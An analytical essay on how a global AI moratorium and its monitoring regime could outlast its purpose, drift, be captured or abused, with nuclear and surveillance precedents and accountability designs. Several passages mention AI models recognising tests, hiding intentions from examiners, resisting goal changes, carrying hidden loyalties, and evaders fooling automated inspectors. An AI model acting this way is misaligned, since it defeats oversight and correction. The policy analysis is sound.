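The table applies Bostrom's formula to three starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 95% | Waiting stops paying when risk reaches |
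|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |

In the model, slow research is a reason to wait less, because waiting achieves little. With the values in the middle row, a government that followed the formula would lift its ban while there was still a 19 percent chance that AI would kill everyone.

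Few governments would accept that. The model counts only people alive today and assumes that a good superintelligence would nearly abolish death. Bostrom himself calculated in 2003 that someone who also counts all possible future generations might accept a delay of over ten million years to make extinction one percentage point less likely. Two people who agreed about the risk could therefore disagree by centuries about when the ban had served its purpose.

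### How a pause gets stuck

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause could backfire. In one, a short moratorium becomes a "de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without declaring it permanent.

A ban could outlast its purpose even if everyone in charge sincerely wanted to end it. People often care much more about what happens today than about what happens later, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Suppose that lifting the ban brings 10 units of immediate danger and 15 units of later benefit, and that officials count anything in the future at half its value. Lifting it today is worth −10 + 7.5, or −2.5, so they refuse. Lifting it next year looks worth half of 15 − 10, or +2.5, so they plan to do that. A year later they make the same calculation and postpone again.

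Officials who discount the future consistently can also keep delaying indefinitely. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they have reason to wait 20 years for a safer system. After 20 years, their successors will have the same reason to wait. Old or sick people would prefer a shorter wait, but they seldom run governments for long.

Competition would normally stop this, because somebody else would build the system first. How likely a pause is to outlast its purpose therefore depends on who imposes it, and Bostrom compares three cases. If the leading developer pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, which at present would take a few months. A national moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it results from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. An exemption for national security could also push the work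 into the military. An international prohibition with good verification would avoid that problem, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent, because nobody would still be developing the technology.

The MIRI draft is a prohibition of this last kind. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift it. If each government were willing in one year out of five, independently of the other, both would be willing in only one year out of 25. Either could leave on its own, but only after giving up its large chip clusters.

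### German and American reactors

Matthew Barnett's main precedents come from nuclear power. On March 14, 2011, three days after the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, German Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium that took Germany's seven oldest reactors offline. An eighth was already shut for repairs, and none of the eight restarted. In June the parliament voted to close those eight permanently and the other nine by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

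Parliament openly voted, by a very large majority, to make the moratorium a permanent ban, so officials didn't just keep renewing it. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium returned the country to an older policy that many voters had never stopped supporting. An AI moratorium might become permanent just as quickly if much of the public already wanted a permanent ban.

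Building a nuclear reactor in the United States is legal with a license, but total nuclear capacity has stayed at roughly 100 gigawatts since 1990. Matthew Barnett attributes this partly to regulators being able to keep tightening licensing requirements without an obvious limit.

Regulation did raise the cost of nuclear plants. During the 1970s officials changed safety rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. But utilities had other reasons to stop building reactors. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil crisis and then grew less than half as fast, while high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, the five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half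 of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings.

More recent history also counts against licensing as the main cause. Between 2012 and 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed 14 large reactors, but companies finished only two. Cheap natural gas had made the others unattractive, and the owners of two half-built reactors in South Carolina gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The commission also let existing plants run longer and at higher power, which helped them produce about a third more electricity than in 1990.

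The nuclear record therefore supports only the claim that strict licensing can help stop an industry already in trouble, which is weaker than Matthew Barnett's claim. AI companies have eager customers and investors, so licensing would probably be the main thing holding them back. Regulators would also face much more pressure to relax it.

Some moratoriums have ended on time, as Matthew Barnett acknowledges. Biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines within about two years. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017. In both cases somebody had written rules for continuing the work, and laboratories could do much of it in small, contained steps.

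### A test that nothing could pass

Writing such rules for superintelligence may be much harder. Matthew Barnett doubted in 2023 that anyone could prove an AI system safe within decades, because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law required proof of safety before a temporary ban could end, the ban would continue by default.

Testing alone can't prove that a system is safe. If a system behaves well in n independent tests, examiners can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it would do something catastrophic less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the system couldn't tell the difference, but models are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested.

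Other regulators don't demand proof that a product will harm no one. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs it knows will harm some patients because it expects them to help many more. An AI agency could also approve a system once the risk was low enough. But officials would have to name an acceptable chance of killing everyone, and any number they chose would look terrible to the public.

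The ban might also hold back the research that could end it. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in 2023 that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on old, weak models. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them. Bostrom partly agrees. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first months after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it. But if MIRI is right that the first attempt has to succeed, researchers need a good enough theory in advance, and it's hard to see what evidence would convince a cautious official that they had one.

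A longer ban could also be more dangerous to lift. Belrose points out that if chips kept doubling in performance per dollar every 2.5 years, they would offer 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could then make a sudden leap in capability once the ban ended. An official who foresaw this would have a good reason to extend the ban again. The MIRI draft's limits on chip and algorithm research would reduce the problem. Governments could also lift the restrictions gradually, but Belrose doubts that they would follow a careful schedule, because by then the decision would have become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

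A commenter on Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that she had argued against a temporary pause in a few countries, whereas many supporters wanted a stopgap until governments could agree on international rules. This is a fair reply to her argument that research would move abroad, but it does less to answer her argument about weak models, which would apply even more strongly to a global halt.

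### Would a lasting ban need a tyranny?

Belrose also objects that the global institutions needed to enforce a real pause would make permanent tyranny too likely. Bostrom had already made a case for very strong global institutions in a 2019 paper on what he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments became much better at stopping individuals from committing terrible crimes and at making states cooperate. Bostrom illustrated this by imagining that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials. A tiny fraction of people would have used one, and no city would have been safe.

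If the hypothesis is true, both gaps in governance have to close. The passage quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post on the paper, calls this a "pro tanto reason" (one that other considerations could outweigh) for stronger surveillance and preventive policing. In an extreme version Bostrom described, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials would watch the video when software flagged something suspicious. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, quotes his caveat that the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is likely, and notes that he discusses the dangers of surveillance at length.

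In a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan considered how long a government with such powers could last. The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and Caplan, who previewed the chapter on Econlib's blog (2005), asked whether that was inherent or just luck. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that they ended through military defeat, as in Nazi Germany, or because a new leader relaxed the system. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he did, and Deng Xiaoping opened up China after Mao. In a later Econlib post (2010), Caplan argued that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation were half-hearted communists who weren't ruthless enough to keep power.

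A totalitarian state that cuts itself off from free countries falls behind them, but if it lets its future leaders see the outside world, some of them lose faith in the system. Its citizens can also compare their country with others, and sometimes leave. In the autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary, which helped to bring down their government within weeks. Under a world government there would be no rivals, no foreign examples and nowhere to flee, so Caplan considers it the main political danger. He sees the main technological danger in anything that solves the problem of succession.

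Caplan generalises from a handful of regimes, and North Korea fits his pattern poorly. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and passed power from father to son in 1994 and 2011, even with a free and much richer South Korea next door. Outside examples seem to weaken a tyranny only if its people can learn about them and act on what they learn.

*Stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites Caplan's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours' own rough calculation for about the next century is below 1 percent. Both numbers are guesses. The nonprofit also accepts that the world may need monitoring regimes to control dangerous technology and that a would-be dictator could capture them, and it doesn't know how to weigh that need against that risk.

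The regime's scope could grow even without a dictator. Like Matthew Barnett, Hanson expects cheaper training to widen it. He adds that no clear line separates AI from other software and that agencies tend to expand anyway. The regulator could become a world government with authority over most computing. Hanson also thinks that regulation works best against concrete harms that have already happened, in industries that aren't changing much, and that AI meets neither condition. But he allows that a bad enough problem could justify even a clumsy remedy.

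MIRI's drafters accept that their agreement carries some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course carries more. The draft partly supports them, since its Executive Council would have no army and no power to tax, and the United States and China could each block what the other wanted. The danger would grow with the regime's scope. The present course could also lead to tyranny, because whoever controls the most capable AI might use it to seize power. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several routes, including much better surveillance and AI systems secretly loyal to one person.

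The disagreement depends largely on how likely an AI catastrophe is, because someone who thinks one is likely will accept much more risk of tyranny to prevent it. Matthew Barnett agrees that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

Caplan's point about foreign examples also applies to a ban that involves no tyranny. Before Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, senators used the cheap fares on routes outside the Civil Aeronautics Board's control as evidence against the board. Germans who regretted closing their reactors could look at France, which kept its reactors running. Under a global AI ban, no country would be running an advanced system for voters elsewhere to judge, so they would have a hard time finding out whether the ban had become unnecessary.

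### Inspectors who never retire

Much of the decay in human institutions comes from the people who staff them. An automated inspector wouldn't get bored after twenty years without a violation, hope for a job at the company it was inspecting, or retire and leave its post to somebody who cared less. Automation could therefore solve Caplan's problem of succession, for a dictatorship or an AI monitoring regime.

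Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 report, *AGI and Lock-In*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people.

Their argument starts from the fact that computers can copy digital information exactly and correct errors by comparing copies. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its goals, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being damaged in a given month, and every month the majority version replaces the damaged ones. With three copies, most of them would be damaged in the same month about once in 28,000 years. With seven, the chance of that happening in a million years would be about 0.04 percent.

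Because circumstances change and people argue about what old words mean, the institution would store minds that understood the founders' intentions as well as text. These minds could be AI systems or detailed simulations of human brains. The institution could restart them whenever a hard case came up, as if the Supreme Court could still consult the drafters of the American constitution. AI staff would do the daily work. To stop them from drifting as they gained experience, the institution could check them against the stored originals or reset them.

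The regime would still have to survive attack. Finnveden and colleagues thought it could if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to create it and given it the means to defend itself. Storing copies in many places would protect it against natural disasters.

All of this assumes that somebody can build AGI that reliably pursues the goals it was given. Governments would set up a monitoring regime because nobody could do that yet, so they couldn't safely hand the regime over to AGI. If they ever could, much of the reason for the ban would be gone. Weaker AI could still check power logs and follow up on alarms, which would help with vigilance but wouldn't make the institution last for millions of years.

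Even if the institution worked as described, the methods that prevent drift would also prevent correction. A system that compares every copy with the original treats a sensible amendment like a corrupted file. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that a powerful AI must be corrigible, meaning that people can change its goals, because new knowledge may show that the first version was wrong. By default the AI would resist such changes, since they would make it worse at achieving its current goals. If the founders of an AI regime told automated inspectors to block all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and researchers later found a safe way to train larger models, the inspectors would still block them.

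Founders could let an authorised group change the instructions, but the regime would then be only as stable as that group. Officials could loosen the rules to please a company or refuse to loosen them out of fear, as they can now. They might also no longer know enough to choose well. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) argues that institutions lose their forecasters when crises keep interrupting the work, and that rebuilding the expertise takes sustained funding that few would provide. It also warns that rules written into AI systems in 2026 could outlast the moral views behind them. The argument is theoretical, but a similar problem arises when people try to change an old computer system after its programmers have left.

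Automated inspectors would also make the same mistakes as each other. The calculation about copies assumes that errors are independent, but any flaw in the original would be in every copy, and error correction would preserve it. In July 2024, for example, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An evader who found a trick that fooled one automated inspector could use it at every data centre. Human inspectors make more mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at once. Letting the automated inspectors learn from experience would help them catch new tricks, but it would also allow the drift that resetting them was supposed to prevent.

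Whoever controlled the instructions would have enormous power. A government that wanted to corrupt a thousand human inspectors would have to persuade or frighten many people, some of whom might talk, but an insider who slipped a hidden loyalty into the software would corrupt all the automated inspectors at once. *Here Are The Pathways* recommends audits that look for such loyalties, but these would work only if the auditors were honest. Automation would also leave fewer people who could object to abuse and expose it, as a contractor did with the bulk collection of telephone records.

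Outside shocks could still end an automated regime. A war could destroy its sensors, or a new kind of computer might fall outside the definitions in its instructions. Its inspectors could report a violation within seconds, but they couldn't make governments impose sanctions. Finnveden and colleagues' very long time spans depend on an institution that can defend itself, and the United States and China are nowhere near creating one. An inspectorate that either government could shut down would last only as long as both wanted it.

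## Institutional designs for keeping the regime accountable

Legislators have long tried to stop agencies from going wrong, so most of the designs they could give an AI inspectorate have already been tried in other fields. Each design targets one or two kinds of failure and usually makes another more likely.

### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to prevent repurposing and to keep laws from outlasting their purpose, because officials who have misused a power must ask for it again. Section 702, a warrantless surveillance power, has had such a clause since 2008. Congress used the 2024 renewal, which came a year after the public learned of the FBI's improper searches under Section 702, to write the bureau's approval procedures into law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant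 dispute* (2026).

The next renewal stalled in April 2026, when the House passed a three-year extension with criminal penalties for abuse but the Senate wouldn't take it up. Congress had already extended the deadline by ten days and now added 45 more, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In June President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats then refused any extension while Pulte was in line for the job, and Trump tied his own support to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). Only a third dispute, over reforms, was about the law itself. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on them.

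Section 702 of FISA lapsed on June 12, although the government says that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). Collection didn't stop, because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire and a secret court had approved a year of surveillance in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The agencies can therefore continue until March 17, 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees are trying to restore the law before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden is holding out for a warrant requirement (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

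Opponents of an AI regime could use a renewal date in the same way, as could people with no view on AI who wanted something else from the government. A lapse can also move a power from statute to executive order. A week before the deadline, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order could have fewer limits than the law it replaced.

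The transition clause is the part most worth copying. If Congress failed to renew an AI law 5 percent of the time, and a grace period let it repair four out of five failures before inspections stopped, inspections would stop at 1 percent of renewal deadlines.

| Renewal due every | Survives 30 years, no grace period | Survives 30 years, with grace period | Average wait for a vote after abuse begins |
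|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 46% | 86% | 1 year |
| 5 years | 74% | 94% | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | 86% | 97% | 5 years |

A law that Congress must renew every two years is as durable with a grace period as a ten-year law is without one, and it gives voters a chance to end an abusive programme every two years instead of every ten. The 5 percent figure is an assumption, however, and a president determined to end the regime would use the grace period to wind it down.

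A scheduled review is safer for the regime than a sunset clause because the regime continues even if the review fails, but it does much less to counter drift. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had both a review every five years and a deadline after 25 years, when its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which removed the deadline. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and the treaty continued unchanged.

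### Separating rules, inspections and punishment

Legislators can also assign rule-writing, inspection and punishment to different people to guard against capture and conflicts of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department likewise broke up the Minerals Management Service, putting royalty collection and rig inspection under separate heads.

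Splitting the Service removed a conflict of interest but didn't improve inspections. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Separation can also leave the people who see a problem unable to act on it. Congress moved America's air accident investigators out of the Transportation Department in 1975 so that they could criticise the aviation regulator freely, but they can only make recommendations to it.

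Separating inspectors from rule-makers is the riskiest division of powers for an AI regime. Inspectors who watch legal training runs would be among the first to notice that models under the threshold were getting more capable. If a separate commission sets the threshold, somebody has to make sure it learns of this and responds. Punishment is easier to separate from the regime's other powers, and American law partly requires that separation. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission must seek penalties for fraud before a jury, not its own judges.

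### Inspectors general, courts and committees

Much of an AI inspectorate's work would be secret, so the public would need representatives who could see it. An inspector general is an auditor inside an agency who reports to the legislature as well as to the agency's head. Congress created the first large group of them in 1978, the same year it set up the surveillance court and shortly after it founded its two intelligence committees. All of these bodies are meant to guard against repurposing, and inspectors general also look for capture and carelessness.

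An inspector general can find things a court can't. The surveillance court normally hears only the government's side, and between 1979 and 2012 it turned down 11 of nearly 34,000 requests. Its presiding judge defended it in 2013 by pointing out that the government had substantially changed or withdrawn about a quarter of its applications over three months. But the court saw only finished applications. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general compared 29 of them with the files meant to support them. Four files were missing, and the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. Most of the errors turned out to be minor, but no judge could have known that from the applications.

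Legislators may learn about a secret programme but be unable to discuss it publicly. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from correcting it, and the public found out only from Snowden's leak that June. The surveillance court's March 2026 order is still unpublished, although the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked in April for its release within 15 days.

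Overseers with access to secret information are also easy to remove. Inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night.

### Resident inspectors

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began keeping at least two inspectors at every nuclear power site. They have offices there, walk around the plant and sit in on its daily meetings. This is meant to reduce the regulator's ignorance, which contributed to the failures at Boeing. Inspectors on site see things that nobody thought to put in a report. But they may also become friends with the people they inspect, so the commission has traditionally limited them to seven years at one plant.

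Resident inspectors still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only an inner lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. GAO later found that the commission's on-site staff had known about some of the symptoms, such as clogged air filters, but hadn't recognised what they meant. The commission's inspector general reported that headquarters had let the reactor run past a proposed shutdown date, partly to spare its owner the cost. Better resident inspectors wouldn't have prevented that decision, and without an inspector general the public might never have learned the reason for it.

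Frequent rotation means that inspectors spend more of their time learning the site. If learning a site takes a year, an inspector who stays three years is a beginner for a third of that time, compared with a seventh for one who stays seven. Pairing inspectors with staggered terms reduces the problem, because one of the two always knows the site. AI data centres also replace their chips and software much faster than nuclear plants replace their pumps, so some of what a long-serving inspector knows would be out of date anyway. Rotating inspectors every two or three years therefore loses less useful knowledge at a data centre than at a nuclear plant.

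### Whistleblowers

In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed his colleagues asleep on duty. A former security manager had already written to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about sleeping guards, but the commission passed the complaint to the plant's owner, which reported that it could find no evidence. The commission confirmed the problem only after a television station showed the film, even though it had two resident inspectors at the site the whole time.

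Whistleblower rules are meant to expose hidden violations and hidden failures of the inspectorate. They usually forbid retaliation and sometimes offer money. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent of what it collects to people whose reports lead to large penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2011. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) supports protections for AI company employees as a light-touch measure that gives governments vital information about risks.

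California adopted such protections in 2025 as part of SB 53, its law on frontier AI. Once an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company has to prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, and courts may award legal fees, according to Gray and Noveroske, writing for the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. But the main protections cover only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a secret training run might have to rely on older, more general laws.

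The MIRI draft treaty goes much further. It covers contractors, suppliers, officials and family members, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, and obliges member states to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that American law once reserved up to 750 visas for Soviet weapons scientists. They left out cash rewards because governments might think these paid citizens to betray their country. The same fear is the main weakness of the asylum clause, because a government could treat any scientist who contacted the treaty's staff as a spy, and some of those scientists might be spies.

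### Planting violations

Airports use a simple version of Rahman's secret tests. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. This directly targets lost vigilance. By showing screeners weapons more often, it should also help counter people's tendency to overlook what they seldom see.

GAO has tested a licensing body in a similar way. In 2007 it reported that its investigators had invented a company, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to hold radioactive material, and received one within 28 days without a site visit. They then altered the licence and arranged to buy far more material than the original allowed. The commission tightened its checks. In a later test, reported in 2016, GAO submitted three applications, and regulators refused two and granted the third.

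An AI inspectorate would need many tests to measure its own performance. Suppose a separate team plants 30 violations a year and good inspectors find 90 percent of them, or 27. If they found only 20 the next year, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because inspectors that good would find so few less than once in 2,000 years. But they would find 25 or fewer by chance about one year in six, so a slow decline would take several years to confirm. Each test also reduces trust somewhat, because an operator who has helped to stage one may learn how to disguise a real violation as a test.

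### Money and published numbers

An agency that depends on yearly budgets can lose its inspectors without any public decision to stop inspecting, as the American tax service did. Independent funding protects an agency from yearly budget cuts, but not from a director who doesn't want to spend the money. Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual appropriation, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's new acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need its next payment, and that July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

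The source of the money matters too. Fees from developers would make the inspectorate depend on the companies it inspects. A levy on AI chips would raise less money if a ban succeeded in reducing chip sales. An endowment would avoid both problems. Congress would need to set aside about $4.8 billion, at returns of 4 percent above inflation, to fund an agency with the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 budget of $191 million. It would then be hard to weaken the agency by cutting its funding, but also hard to discipline it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recommends lasting non-industry funding for a different kind of monitor, an international group that looks for signs of uncontrolled AI in public data. It describes this funding as the most useful structural change available and suggests that philanthropists could start providing it now.

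Publishing inspection rates is the easiest defence against drift. An inspectorate that cut its checks by 10 percent a year would halve them in under seven years, and no single cut would look alarming. If the rates were public, outsiders could see the trend. For example, the intelligence director's office said that the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data had "slightly increased" from 2024 to 2025, but readers could see from the published counts that they had risen 34 percent, from 5,518 to 7,413.

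A published count also gives officials a reason to do many easy inspections instead of a few hard ones. To avoid this problem in safety testing, Mehta proposes weighting each hour by how much access the tester had. An hour with a model's full internal workings counts as 1 and an hour with only the public version counts as 0.2, so 1,000 hours of superficial testing would be reported as 200. The weights are illustrative. An inspectorate could score its site visits in the same way.

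### The accountability clauses of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues rely more on rivalry between the United States and China than on any of these designs. The treaty's staff must pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to both governments, and each government runs its own verification effort alongside the common one. If the treaty's inspectors became careless or lenient with a company, two intelligence services would have the evidence to notice. The head of the staff serves a four-year term, renewable once, and can be recalled by the Executive Council at any time.

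The draft also includes a way to keep thresholds from becoming outdated. The Technical Body may test legally trained models to see how much ability a given amount of computation now produces, and it uses the results to propose new limits. This links inspection closely to rule-making, but any lasting change still needs the Council's approval.

The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus, while other parties may only recommend changes. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to decide anything. If a country without a Council seat thought the regime had become abusive or outlasted its purpose, it could complain to the Council or leave. Even after giving up its chip clusters and leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it broke the limits.

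The consensus rule creates a worse problem for inspections. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it within 12 hours. This stronger rule hasn't been much use, because no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States and China might also refuse to sign a treaty that let others into their military sites against their will. Even so, the draft's inspections would work best against countries that aren't on the Council, which are the least likely to build a frontier model.

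### SB 53 and independent verifiers

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, defends this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, since acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed. It credits the approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It argues that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

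Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. This is a fair criticism of SB 53 as a monitoring regime, because the state couldn't tell a company that followed its published plan carelessly from one that followed it well unless somebody inside spoke up.

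Independent verifiers could fill the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a single system to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. It finds that even the best current outside assessments lack practices that are standard in older industries, such as auditors drawing extensively on non-public information. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

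Somebody still has to choose the verifiers and pay them. TNW (2026) reported in September that California had not settled who could serve as a verifier under another law, SB 813, while the EU had already appointed a panel of 60 scientists, no more than three from any country. TNW also described an investigation in which one company provided the funding, the model under examination and the AI tool that did much of the work. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model's statements to them were deceptive.

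The best evidence on how to hire verifiers comes from polluting factories in Gujarat, India, which by law had to pay for their own environmental audits. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the audit rules for about half of 473 plants. A central fund paid these plants' auditors, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered most. California could copy all of them, but it would have far fewer qualified auditors to assign, and judging whether an AI model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke.

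### Regulating developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, rather than any model above a compute threshold. The proposal is meant to address policy drift. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that California had just considered.

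They also doubt that any definition of training compute will hold up for long. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, regulators must decide whether to count the computation that produced the data. They must also decide how to treat failed runs, models that keep learning after release, and small models designed by large ones. Each answer gives companies a new way to stay just below the threshold. A company's total spending is harder to disguise, and a law aimed at the company can also cover matters that a model threshold can't, such as how the company protects its algorithms from theft.

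This would work well for the five to ten American firms at the frontier, at least while frontier AI stays expensive. It would not cover the evader with 16 chips, who would never spend enough to qualify, so a long moratorium would also need a limit on chip clusters. Covering so few companies also makes capture easier, because the agency would deal with the same few people every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, so their proposal could support anything from light reporting duties to strict licensing.

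### Safeguards in the macro-prudential proposal

Mehta, who borrows from banking regulation, is unusual in planning for both capture of the regulator and abuse by it. To prevent capture, the plan would require officials to disclose private meetings with companies and to wait before taking jobs at AI laboratories. To prevent abuse, it would punish officials who use safety reports for other purposes, keep model weights and user data out of the reports, let companies challenge major decisions in court, and require the legislature to reauthorise the system periodically. Mehta wants these protections in place from the first voluntary pilot.

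To counter drift, the regulator would also publish an index of how fast AI capabilities were rising and explain publicly whether it was tightening controls in response. It could choose not to tighten them, but would have to explain that choice too. Controls would also loosen when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government. Loosening them is risky for a regime trying to prevent a single catastrophe, since a slow year might just mean that developers were hiding their progress. Mehta concedes that the safeguards reduce the danger of abuse without removing it, and that the numbers could create false confidence.

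### Where the designs conflict

Mehta's oversight board has seats for AI laboratories and for civil society. The laboratories would resist a government that tried to misuse their data, but they would also be supervising their own regulator. Even officials whom politicians can't dismiss or defund depend on industry for most of their technical help. The pool of experts is tiny, and its members move between government and industry. Of the people credited in the Carnegie guide, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, another now works for the California emergency office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser, Dean Ball, who had earlier worked in the White House, has moved to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but an agency that barred all such people would have few experts left to hire.

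A monitoring regime needs some secrecy, but secrecy makes it harder to hold accountable. If inspectors published where their cameras were weak, evaders would use the information. If they published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether a year with few reported violations reflected compliance or lax inspection. Inspectors could partly address this by publishing totals without naming sites and releasing the details a few years later. This is difficult in international regimes. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence agencies share information on the condition that nobody passes it on without permission, potentially not even to oversight bodies. An American inspector general could therefore lose access to evidence just because it came from a foreign partner.

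Sunset clauses conflict with almost every other design. A long-term resident programme, an endowment or a career path for inspectors makes sense only if people expect the agency to exist in ten years. Skilled staff would start looking for other work before each deadline, and companies would have a reason to delay expensive compliance until they knew whether the regime would be renewed. Legislators can reduce these problems by applying sunsets only to the most intrusive powers, such as interviewing researchers, which need regular renewal more than a register of chips does.

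### A national inspectorate, worked through

An American version could combine these parts. Congress would pass a permanent law requiring owners of large chip clusters to register them and admit inspectors. The powers to question researchers and read private code would expire every six years, with a one-year grace period. A commission would set the thresholds, its inspectorate would check the sites, and only a court could impose penalties. Inspectors would work on site in pairs and serve staggered three-year terms, and an endowment would pay them.

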